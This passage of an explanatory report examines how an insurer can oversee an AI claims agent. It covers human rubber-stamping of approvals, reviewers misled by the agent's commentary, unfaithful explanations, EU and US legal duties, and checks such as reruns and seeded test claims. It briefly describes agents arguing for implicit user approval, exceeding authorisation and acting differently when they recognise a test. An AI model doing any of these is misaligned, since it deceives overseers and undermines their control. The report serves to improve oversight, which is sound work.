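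The models in that experiment are now very old, but a newer study supports the same conclusion. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked participants to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. People who read the model's ordinary explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate. Participants' estimates improved when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence.

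So a minimum length for explanations could make the insurer's reviewers worse at catching errors. A handler might trust the mistaken seeping-joint payment more because its record contains a fuller argument for a burst pipe. The experiments used answers to questions rather than records of agents' actions, so the size of the effect in a claims department is unknown.

Explanations may mislead automated reviewers too. The reviewer in Anthropic's auto mode is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's commentary. Anthropic removes the commentary because an agent could use it to argue that the user had implicitly approved an action. When the developers tried including both the commentary and the results of the tool calls, the reviewer did worse on a test set of real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. The set contained only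 52 actions, and the trial doesn't separate the effect of the commentary from that of the tool results.

The insurer could use only half of this design. The claims agent gets the plumber's report from a tool call, so a reviewer without access to tool results could not know that the joint had been seeping. The insurer's reviewer should see the claim file and the requested payment, but not the agent's argument for paying.

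Withholding the explanation might cause the reviewer to miss something it would have pointed out. A handler could avoid most of this problem by deciding the claim before reading the explanation. If the handler and the agent reach different decisions, the explanation can then help to show where they disagree.

### How often do people approve?

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to take an action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier account of auto mode gave a figure of 93%.

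A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 99% of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. Judging reviewers requires knowing which requests were bad, so Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. If a tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran.

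The testers rejected 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer, working on the same commands, blocked 89%. The published totals are enough to work out how the two sets of judgments overlapped:

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the human testers and the automated reviewer to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the automated reviewer alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. They therefore rarely caught what it missed, which an organisation might expect a human to do as a second line of defence.

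These results call for some caution because Anthropic published them to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers had no code of their own at risk. The dangerous commands were also obvious, which presumably made them easier for the software to catch. Its earlier version missed 17% of the 52 real actions. Even with these results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

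#### Fatigue

The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits alert fatigue, in which people who see many harmless alerts stop paying attention to them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

Some users also avoid permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes another study by Anthropic, in which new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions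 and experienced users granted it more autonomy. Some of this presumably reflects justified trust from people who have seen the agent do well, but the permission checks don't distinguish that trust from impatience.

Users approve nearly every command, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were bad, and a user may reject a plan merely to adjust it. Still, users evidently do read some of what the agent shows them. A plan arrives before the work starts and concerns something the user cares about, while a permission request interrupts the work for approval of one command.

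The insurer could use this difference by asking a handler to approve how the agent will treat a type of claim, such as leaks with more than one possible cause, rather than every payment. It should also be careful with warnings. If a length rule flags 2% of both right and wrong decisions, 10,000 claims produce 200 warnings. If the agent is right 80% of the time, 160 of those warnings are about right decisions. Handlers would soon learn to ignore the warnings, including the 40 about wrong decisions.

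### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green questions whether organisations should rely on reviewers at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies require, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong and overriding it. Green also argues that policies that rely on this oversight do harm, because they make flawed systems appear safe and let the blame for errors fall on the people who approved them.

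Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, then provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead. The burden of proof would fall on the agency, which couldn't meet it just by having a person sign off on decisions.

The testers' 13.6% fits the first step of Green's argument, but the response to plans suggests that people's performance varies with the task. Weak review can also be better than none, since the testers stopped 143 dangerous commands. Green's second step is harder to answer. An insurer that believes its handlers catch most errors might let the agent pay larger claims, which would leave it worse off than having no reviewers and a low limit on payments.

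If handlers caught only 13.6% of wrong payments and each error cost $500, reviewing a wrong payment would save $68 on average. At $50 per review, the insurer would gain only $18 per review on average, even if every payment in the queue were wrong. Claims handlers are trained for their work and may do far better than hired testers, but the insurer can't assume they will.

### Conditions for useful review

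Reviewers need enough time to read the evidence. An article from O'Reilly, the technology publisher, warns, as Kaptein and colleagues do, that hurried reviewers rubber-stamp requests. The article is an opinion piece without measurements, but arithmetic supports its warning. A person who receives 300 decisions an hour has 12 seconds for each. If software settles 95% of them, the person has four minutes for each of the remaining 15, which is enough to read a plumber's report.

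O'Reilly proposes that people write the limits of an agent's authority in advance and that software enforce them, so that only exceptions reach a reviewer. In the proposal's example, an insurance agent may quote for properties worth up to £10 million, so a senior underwriter reviews a £15 million property but none of the £2 million ones. The agent's justification and confidence are recorded for the reviewer and later audits, but they cannot authorise a quote above the limit, which removes part of the incentive to make the record look good. However, the design also escalates decisions with low stated confidence, so an overconfident agent could still make a bad decision within its limits without the underwriter seeing it.

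The same design shows the reviewer the information the agent had when it decided, and lets the reviewer approve, change or stop the proposal. If the reviewer overrides a block, the software rechecks the facts before acting, in case they have changed. The design also limits how often an agent can escalate, for example to three times an hour, and suspends an agent that reaches the limit. This protects the reviewer from too many requests, but a storm could bring the insurer dozens of doubtful claims in an hour, and a low limit would then suspend the agent for correctly escalating them.

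The insurer also needs to measure how many errors its handlers catch, which it can do by mixing claims with known answers into the queue. It should separately count how often they reject correct payments, because a handler who refers every claim back would catch every error but be no use. If handlers catch few wrong payments, a second signature on each claim is unlikely to help much, since two people reading the same persuasive explanation may well make the same mistake. It would be better to start by giving each handler fewer claims, or by hiding the explanation until the handler has decided.

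## Do the checks meet what laws and standards require?

Some laws require records, and others require true and specific reasons for a decision. An insurer that uses an agent, for example, may have to show a regulator what the agent did and tell a customer why it refused a claim. A logging rule can help with the records. None of the laws below sets a minimum length for an explanation, a minimum number of options or a minimum confidence score.

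The lapsed-policy denial is a useful test. Suppose the customer asks why the agent refused the claim, and the insurer can send one of two explanations:

- "Policy lapsed 3 May; loss dated 9 May." (38 characters)
- "The claim was reviewed carefully and the best option was selected." (66 characters)

Only the second passes Waxell's default minimum of 50, but it contains nothing to dispute. A customer who had renewed the policy on 2 May could use the first to show that the insurer had made a mistake.

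### Does the EU AI Act cover a claims agent?

The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk. PensionsEurope (2026) points out in a consultation response that the insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance.

On 19 May, the European Commission published draft guidelines on the list, according to Lehtmets (2026). The law firm William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* reports that the draft leaves out systems used solely for claims management. The home insurer's agent is therefore probably outside the high-risk rules, although the final guidelines could differ. The high-risk rules would apply to an insurer that used an agent to price health cover, so the rest of the test treats the claims agent as if it were high-risk.

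#### The new dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of the high-risk duties from August 2026, the date many compliance pages still give. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The regulation cites late technical standards and the late appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay.

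The Omnibus did not change the wording of the articles on logs and oversight (Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26). None of them appears in the list of amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The duties don't apply to an agent in use before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Insurers replace the models behind their agents fairly often, and a new model could well count as a significant change, so the exemption may not last long.

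### What the Act requires of logs

Article 12 is about what the system must be able to record. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. The log has to cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
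- helping the provider, the company that supplies the system, to monitor it after release;
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to monitor how it operates.

The article doesn't mention reasons, alternatives or confidence scores. It specifies log entries only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

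For the denied claim, a sensible log would include the claim file the agent read, the model version, the tool calls and the denial. The log could also include either explanation without affecting whether it meets Article 12. Because Article 12 describes automatic recording, Waxell's decision records are a weak basis for compliance, since the developer must write code to submit them. Waxell's automatic record of tool calls is closer to what the article describes.

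*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a broader reading of the Act's logging duty. According to the paper, logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient where humans and AI share high-risk work, because many failures come from confused roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. If a handler was supposed to confirm every denial and didn't, a log of the agent's actions alone might not reveal it. This is a good reason to log handovers and approvals, but Article 12 doesn't list them.

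#### How long to keep them

Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the period. Financial institutions, probably including insurers, keep the logs with the other documents that financial services law requires.

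Waxell's default retention period of 90 days is about half the minimum. A retention setting also proves little by itself. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that companies often have a retention policy but can't prove that it covers a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. An insurer that logs every denial but never reviews the logs would not be monitoring the system.

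### What the Act requires of human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

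Article 26 adds that deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. According to IAPP, the evidence for this is a named reviewer, the reviewer's powers, the event that triggers an intervention, the escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally, rather than an organisational chart alone.

The 66-character explanation gives a handler nothing to interpret, even though it is longer than the 38-character one, which gives two dates to check. A confidence score of 0.95 doesn't give anyone the authority to reverse a denial. If a failed check only produces a warning, the denial letter may have gone out before the handler reads the warning. A person with every power in Article 14 may still approve nearly everything, as Anthropic's testers did.

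*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on the Commission's Futurium discussion site, argues that each action an agent takes needs its own evidence of oversight, because individually harmless calls can add up to harm. For example, an agent that may read, export and delete data could use those permissions in sequence to steal it. The post proposes that software permit, deny or send for review every consequential action, with a recorded reason and a risk score that includes its uncertainty. A risk score of 0.4 deserves more caution if the risk could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85 than if the range is 0.35 to 0.45.

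Remy Wehrung objected in a reply to the post that the more basic question is why anyone gave the agent those three permissions together. Wehrung also warned that oversight tools can themselves be opaque and that constant checking can become excessive. Henri Sirkkavaara answered that nobody can test the justification for the permissions without evidence of what the agent did with them. They largely agreed in the end that both the justification and the evidence are needed.

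These are contributors' views, not the Commission's position. The post also promotes Vaara, an open-source tool that does what the post recommends. The post concedes that the Act doesn't prescribe a technical design for oversight, so requiring evidence for every action is one interpretation of Article 14. That interpretation is reasonable for a claims agent because each denial affects a different customer.

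### What Article 86 requires of explanations

Article 86 of the Act gives an affected person the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). The right applies only if the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

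The 38-character explanation contains the main elements of the denial, though a customer might need them in a full sentence. It leaves out the AI system's role, so the insurer would have to add that an agent compared the dates and made the decision without a handler. The 66-character explanation contains neither the main elements of the denial nor the AI system's role. A list reading "pay, deny, refer" would show the customer what the agent could have done, but not why it chose to deny.

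This right, set out in Article 86, began to apply on 2 August 2026, even though the Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, confirms that date for the provisions that weren't postponed. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), a government guide from before the Omnibus, gives the same date for Article 86.

However, the right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk under Annex III don't apply until December 2027. A company could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. A customer could reply that legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to delay it. The text supports both arguments to some extent, so a customer who needs an explanation before then would do better to rely on data protection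 law.

### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet case

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, can apply whether or not a system is on the high-risk list. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Where such a decision is allowed, for example because it is necessary for a contract, the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" on request.

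An agent that refuses an insurance claim on its own would very probably fall under these articles. This may still be true if a handler signs off on its answers. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union treated a credit score as an automated decision when another company draws strongly on it. Similar reasoning would apply to an insurer whose handlers nearly always adopt the agent's answer.

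The Court explained what "meaningful information" requires in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet resisted explaining the assessment in detail, citing trade secrets as part of its reason.

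The Court held that the person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person couldn't use either to contest the decision. The Court suggested that a company might explain to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

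For the denied claim, the insurer might write: "Our automated system compared the date of your loss, 9 May, with the date your policy ended, 3 May. It would have gone on to assess your claim if the loss had happened before the policy ended." If true, this explanation is much closer to what the Court described than either one in the decision record. If a stray note in the file had caused the denial, the letter would be wrong even though it is clear and specific.

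The "actually applied" requirement is therefore the hardest to meet with a language model. The experiments on planted hints found that a model's explanation often omits a factor that changed its answer, so the insurer can't simply copy the agent's text into the letter. It is unclear how much a court would expect an insurer to know about a rented model when the provider hides the model's reasoning. At a minimum, the insurer would need to know which data the agent received and which rules it was supposed to apply.

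Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, published an article that describes Article 86 as overshadowed by the GDPR right for this reason. Article 86 could still matter where a human makes the decision after reading a high-risk system's output, since it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated.

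### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US credit law has some of the most specific rules on giving reasons for decisions. These rules are a good test of whether a required explanation has to be meaningful, though they don't apply to insurance claims.

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the statement of reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't merely say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score.

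Under the regulation's official interpretation, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how each factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be enough if that was a principal reason.

A lender that applied Waxell's length check to these statements would reject some ordinary ones. Regulation B's sample form includes "Unable to verify income", which has 23 characters, and "No credit file", which has 14. "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" has 50 and would barely pass. A sample reason satisfies the law only if it is the real reason, so a lender can't have its agent pick whichever entry looks closest.

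The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B for most lenders, applied these rules to complex algorithms in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023. Under the first, a lender isn't excused because its model is too complicated to explain. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check the current status of each circular before citing it. The lender's duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, which the bureau couldn't repeal by withdrawing guidance.

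Here too, keeping records is a separate duty from giving reasons. Lenders generally have to keep consumer applications and related records for 25 months, but a lender that kept every record and sent vague reasons would still break the law.

For insurance claims, the relevant requirements are in state law. California's claims regulations, for example, require an insurer that denies a policyholder's claim to list every basis for the denial in writing, with the facts and legal grounds for each. The dates of the loss and the lapse would supply the facts, but the insurer would also have to cite the policy term that limits cover to losses before the lapse.

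The table applies the federal credit rule by analogy, as if the denial were a refused loan.

| Duty | "Policy lapsed 3 May; loss dated 9 May." | The 66-character sentence | A list of options or a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs (AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Human oversight (AI Act, Article 14) | Helps the handler check the denial | No help | A reliable score could help choose cases for review |
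| Explanation (AI Act, Article 86) | Main elements present, role of the AI missing | Fails | Fails |
| Meaningful information (GDPR, Article 15) | Useful start, but doesn't explain how the system used the data | Fails | Fails |
| Specific principal reasons (US credit, by analogy) | Passes if it was the real reason | Fails | Fails |

### The FINOS framework

Some organisations will turn to a standard or an industry framework for more practical instructions. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, publishes one for AI. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability* recommends four levels of recording, depending on the stakes:

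| Tier | Suggested use | Main records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low-stakes work under human oversight | Basic security events, plus a document that justifies keeping so little |
| 1 | Moderate stakes, development and testing | Prompts, data sources, tool calls and final decisions |
| 2 | Customer-facing decisions and regulated activities | Tier 1, plus reasoning before tool calls, plain-language explanations and, when feasible, confidence and alternatives |
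| 3 | High-risk financial transactions and fully autonomous systems | Tiers 1 and 2, plus detailed reasoning, full context, tamper-evident logs and real-time monitoring |

An agent that pays or denies claims on its own would belong in Tier 3. Tier 1 is enough to reconstruct what happened but not why. Tier 0 can be reasonable for some low-stakes work, where FINOS considers the risk of leaking customer data from a log greater than the benefit of an audit trail.

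The advice to log reasoning before tool calls improves on Waxell's order of fields, but the agent may still choose denial before it writes the reasoning. A developer should ask for the reasoning before the agent chooses.

Like Operad, FINOS also asks why the agent rejected each alternative, and it adds a question about what contributed to the agent's confidence.

#### Hidden reasoning

Some model providers hide part of the reasoning trace from their customers. FINOS warns that an organisation using one of their models can't capture the complete reasoning and so can't achieve full Tier 3 compliance, however much it spends. The organisation should record this limitation in its risk analysis.

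The warning is in tension with FINOS's claims that a Tier 3 audit trail directly satisfies Article 12(1) and that Tiers 0 and 1 fall short for high-risk systems in Annex III. The framework doesn't say whether Tier 2 is sufficient. If full Tier 3 were necessary, companies using models with hidden reasoning couldn't comply with Article 12.

The text of Article 12 doesn't support so strict a view. It requires automatic records of relevant events, and Tier 1 already covers data sources, times, tool calls and decisions. A well-designed Tier 1 log might therefore satisfy Article 12(1) if it also serves the three purposes in Article 12(2). A Tier 3 log would very probably satisfy the recording requirement, but FINOS is an industry body, and regulators don't have to accept its assurance.

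FINOS warns that logs only the operator can produce or vouch for "satisfy the form of Article 12 record-keeping but weaken its purpose". It recommends hash chains or digests that an outsider can check.

### ISO/IEC 24970

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been preparing a standard on logging by AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970. In 2025 it was a draft for national bodies to vote on, so an insurer should check whether a final version has come out before writing it into a contract. The FINOS page cites a different standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI in general.

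A company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the AI Act requirements that the standard covers, provided the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. A standard on logging could therefore help a provider with Article 12, but not an insurer that has to explain a denial under Article 86 or the GDPR. A published ISO standard doesn't automatically carry this presumption, but Europe can adopt its text for this purpose, possibly with changes.

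## Which checks test the decision itself?

Suppose an agent denies an insurance claim because the policy lapsed on 3 May and the loss occurred on 9 May. The insurer can defend the denial only if both dates are right and the agent used them to decide. A program can look up the dates to check that they are right, then change one and rerun the claim to test whether the agent used it. Other checks compare the decision itself, rather than the explanation, with a second opinion, a known answer or a fixed limit.

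### Comparing cited facts with the database

The developer gives each fact, such as the date the policy ended, the date of the loss or the invoice total, its own field in the decision record so that it is easy to compare. Before the agent pays or denies the claim, a program checks each value against the system it came from. The program sends the claim to a handler if any value doesn't match or if the record contains no facts.

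| Explanation | Facts to look up | Result | Was the decision right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Policy lapsed 3 May; loss dated 9 May." | Two dates | Pass | Yes |
| "The claim was reviewed carefully and the best option was selected." | None | Refer to a handler | No |
| "The policy covers sudden escape of water, and the plumber's invoice supports the amount." | A policy clause and an invoice total | Pass | No |

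The first two results are the opposite of what Waxell's "Full Decision Audit" template would produce, and both are better. The third record is harder to check because both of its facts are correct, but it omits the second page of the plumber's report, and a program that looks up cited facts can't detect omissions.

The insurer could also require the agent to state the cause of the damage, cite the page that supports it, and quote the exact words. A program can confirm that the words are on that page, but the agent could still quote only from the first page.

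The lookups take very little computation, although someone has to connect the program to the policy and claims systems. The database can also be wrong. If the customer renewed on 2 May and the insurer hasn't recorded it yet, the agent and the program will both read the old end date, and the check will confirm a mistaken denial.

### Changing a fact and running the claim again

To test whether the loss date produced the denial, the developer copies the claim file, changes 9 May to 1 May throughout the copy, and runs the agent on both versions with the payment tool disconnected. The agent should stop denying the claim for a lapse when given the edited file. If it denies the claim just as often, the date probably wasn't the reason.

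One run of each version isn't enough. If the agent pays an ambiguous claim 80% of the time and denies it otherwise, two runs on the same file will differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Almost a third of single-run comparisons would therefore suggest an effect where there is none.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated such tests with a system called CHIVE. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a program with a function named randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, the model claimed that the inputs 10 and 2 would give numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently misled it.

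For its evaluation data, CHIVE works in four steps:

1. It collects 30 responses to each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that determines whether a response shows it.
3. The same model, working as an agent, edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways. After each edit, CHIVE collects 30 new responses, and another model answers the fixed question for each.
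4. A judge model scores how well these experiments support the proposed cause.

An edit counts as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the rate moves by 15 points or less. An investigation costs about $1.90 in calls to Opus, plus the cost of running the model under test.

#### Do explanations predict what an edit will change?

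Karvonen and colleagues used the measured results to test explanations. If an explanation identifies the real cause, it should help a reader predict which edits will change the behaviour. Five models, from a small Gemma to Claude Opus 4.8, made these predictions first from a transcript alone and then with an explanation from the model that had produced the transcript. Their predictions were no better with the explanations.

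Training two models on CHIVE's findings led them to write explanations that helped the weaker readers but misled the stronger ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. Three tools that read a model's internal activity didn't help. With Gemma as the model under test, Opus 4.8 had an AUROC of 0.814 from the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with each tool.

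A simpler idea is to ask the model whether a change to its input would alter its answer. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on two Qwen models, using online posts about personal disputes to which the user had added an opinion about who was at fault. They asked each model whether removing the opinion would change its answer, then checked the reply against what the model answered without the opinion.

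| Model giving the prediction | Said "yes" when the answer would change | Said "yes" when it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 82% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 11% | 0% |

Before training, one model always answered yes and the other always answered no, so their answers were uninformative. Training made the smaller model much better, but probably not by giving it special insight into itself, because in a separate experiment a different model trained on the same data predicted its behaviour just as well.

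The main tests used models without reasoning traces, but a trace can also omit the cause of a decision. A version of Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on had to choose two programmes from a list of 14. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its trace cited the show's fame. When CHIVE moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it only 4 times. The show's fame hadn't changed, so it can't explain the difference.

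These results don't show how often ordinary explanations are wrong, because CHIVE looks for odd behaviour with a clear cause. Karvonen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mayne and colleagues in which models' explanations did help readers predict decisions about data in tables. A claims file contains both structured data, such as dates and amounts, and unstructured text, such as the plumber's report.

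#### Reruns for the claims agent

For the seeping joint, the useful edit is to remove the second page of the plumber's report. If the agent pays in all 30 runs with that page and all 30 without it, the page has no effect on its decision, and a handler should find out why. A developer who changed only the facts cited in the explanation would miss this, because the explanation doesn't mention the page. Removing each document in turn would catch it.

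At $0.10 per run, running the original file and two edited versions thirty times each costs $9. That is less than a $50 review, but it is a lot to spend on every $650 claim, and the customer has to wait. Reruns therefore suit large claims and samples better than routine work.

Reruns can also mislead. If the policy had lapsed and the leak was gradual, either fact would justify a denial, so changing only the date might leave the decision the same even though the agent had used the date. An edit can also change more than one thing, and Karvonen and colleagues discarded about a tenth of their candidate tests for this reason. As with any test of faithfulness, an agent that applies the wrong exclusion will still pass if it reports that exclusion honestly.

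### A second decision

A second system can decide the same claim without seeing the first system's answer or explanation. If they agree, the payment or denial goes ahead. If not, the claim goes to a handler. The extra run costs little, so the value of the check depends mainly on how often both systems make the same mistake.

Suppose each of the two systems is wrong on 200 of 1,000 claims, and they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong. An error costs $500, a review costs $50, and the reviewer is always right.

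| Errors the systems share | Claims sent to a handler | Share of agreed decisions that are right | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (independent errors) | 320 | 94% | $36,000 |
| 100 | 200 | 88% | $60,000 |
| 200 (identical errors) | 0 | 80% | $100,000 |

Reviewing every claim would cost $50,000, and the second system is cheaper only if the two systems share fewer than 75 of their 200 errors. In the last row they never disagree, so the insurer pays for a second system that doesn't catch any errors.

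Two systems can share an error because they run on the same model, or on different models that learned from similar text. They may also receive the same bad input. If the scanner dropped the second page of the plumber's report, adding more models won't recover the sentence about the joint. A case note saying that the first agent approved the claim would show the second system an answer it wasn't supposed to see. Even models from different companies can share most of their errors, as the three models did in the software-repair experiments by Kaddour and colleagues.

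The insurer can reduce the errors that the two systems share by using a second model from another company and having it read the original scans instead of text that the first system extracted. For simple questions, such as whether the loss came after the policy ended, an ordinary program is a better second check than another language model. Running both systems on closed claims would show how many errors they share.

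### Models that grade explanations

Some organisations may have a language model grade each explanation. This is fast and cheap, but researchers have known for several years that such graders can be biased towards longer text. A grader with this bias would in effect reintroduce a length rule that is harder to see.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 as judges on 50 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was about 2.8 times as long as the other, mostly because of padding, so a fair judge should have called a tie. Each model's score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

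| Judge | Pairs won by the longer answer, minus pairs won by the shorter | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −6 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −2 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12 | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 22 | +0.44 |

Claude's difference of six pairs could be due to chance. The paper's statement that all five models preferred concise answers is inconsistent with its scores. When the shorter answer was missing real content, all five models chose the complete one in at least 88% of cases, so they weren't judging by length alone.

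Formatting had an even larger effect. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content. On a subset of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time on average.

Other recent results conflict. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges, including newer models, and found a length preference below 0.011 in all of them. However, it used a different measure and only one set of grading instructions, and it warns against generalising. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that can also process images and found that some strongly favoured the wordier of two answers with the same meaning. An insurer whose files contain photographs might well use such a judge.

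The preference depends on the judge and the task, so the insurer has to test its own grader. It could take 50 explanations, pad each one with sentences that add no facts, and compare the grades.

Even an unbiased grader can reward a well-written argument for a wrong payment if it sees only the explanation. If it also sees the claim file, it is making a second decision, and the first answer may sway it. It is safer to ask the grader a narrow question with a verifiable answer, such as whether the explanation accounts for every page of the plumber's report.

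### Sampling audits

In a sampling audit, the insurer picks finished claims at random and has a handler decide each one again without seeing the agent's answer. This tests the result directly and doesn't depend on the record. If a share p of decisions is wrong, the chance that a sample of n claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.02 and a 95% chance, n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3, so the insurer needs 149 claims. At $50 each, the audit costs $7,450. If the agent were wrong on 20% of claims, the insurer would need a sample of only 14.

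The calculation assumes that handlers recognise every error in the sample. If they recognise only half, the visible error rate is 1%, and the sample has to grow to 299.

Finding an error is also easier than measuring how common errors are. If the true error rate is 2%, a sample of 149 contains about three errors on average. An insurer that finds exactly three can conclude only that the rate is probably between 0.4% and 6%. If it finds none, the rate is probably below 2%.

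A simple random sample may contain very few of the claims that matter most. If one payment in twenty is above $3,000, a sample of 149 will include about seven payments that large. The insurer can draw a separate sample of large payments, and another of denials, because a wrongly denied customer suffers a different kind of harm. An audit also comes too late to stop the payments it examines, so it is mainly useful for finding patterns that the developer can fix.

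#### Claims with known answers

Random samples often miss rare problems. Suppose one claim in 500 has a decisive sentence on a later page, as in the seeping joint example. A sample of 149 claims has about a 26% chance of including at least one such claim.

The insurer can instead add claims with known answers to the agent's queue, with the payment tool set to a dummy account. These seeded claims work best in pairs that differ in one sentence. In one version, the plumber writes that the joint had been seeping for months, and the other version omits that sentence. An agent that pays both claims has overlooked the sentence, and one that denies both may be denying leak claims regardless of what the plumber writes.

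An experienced handler has to write these claims, but the insurer can rerun them whenever it changes the model or the prompt. Thirty pairs would reveal a serious weakness, although an agent that decided all thirty seeping-joint claims correctly could still get nearly 10% of similar claims wrong. The insurer should withhold some pairs from the developer, who might otherwise tune the prompt to those files. It should also make the test claims look ordinary, because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently.

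Seeded claims can't give the overall error rate, since someone chose them for their difficulty. The insurer needs random samples for that.

### Limits on actions

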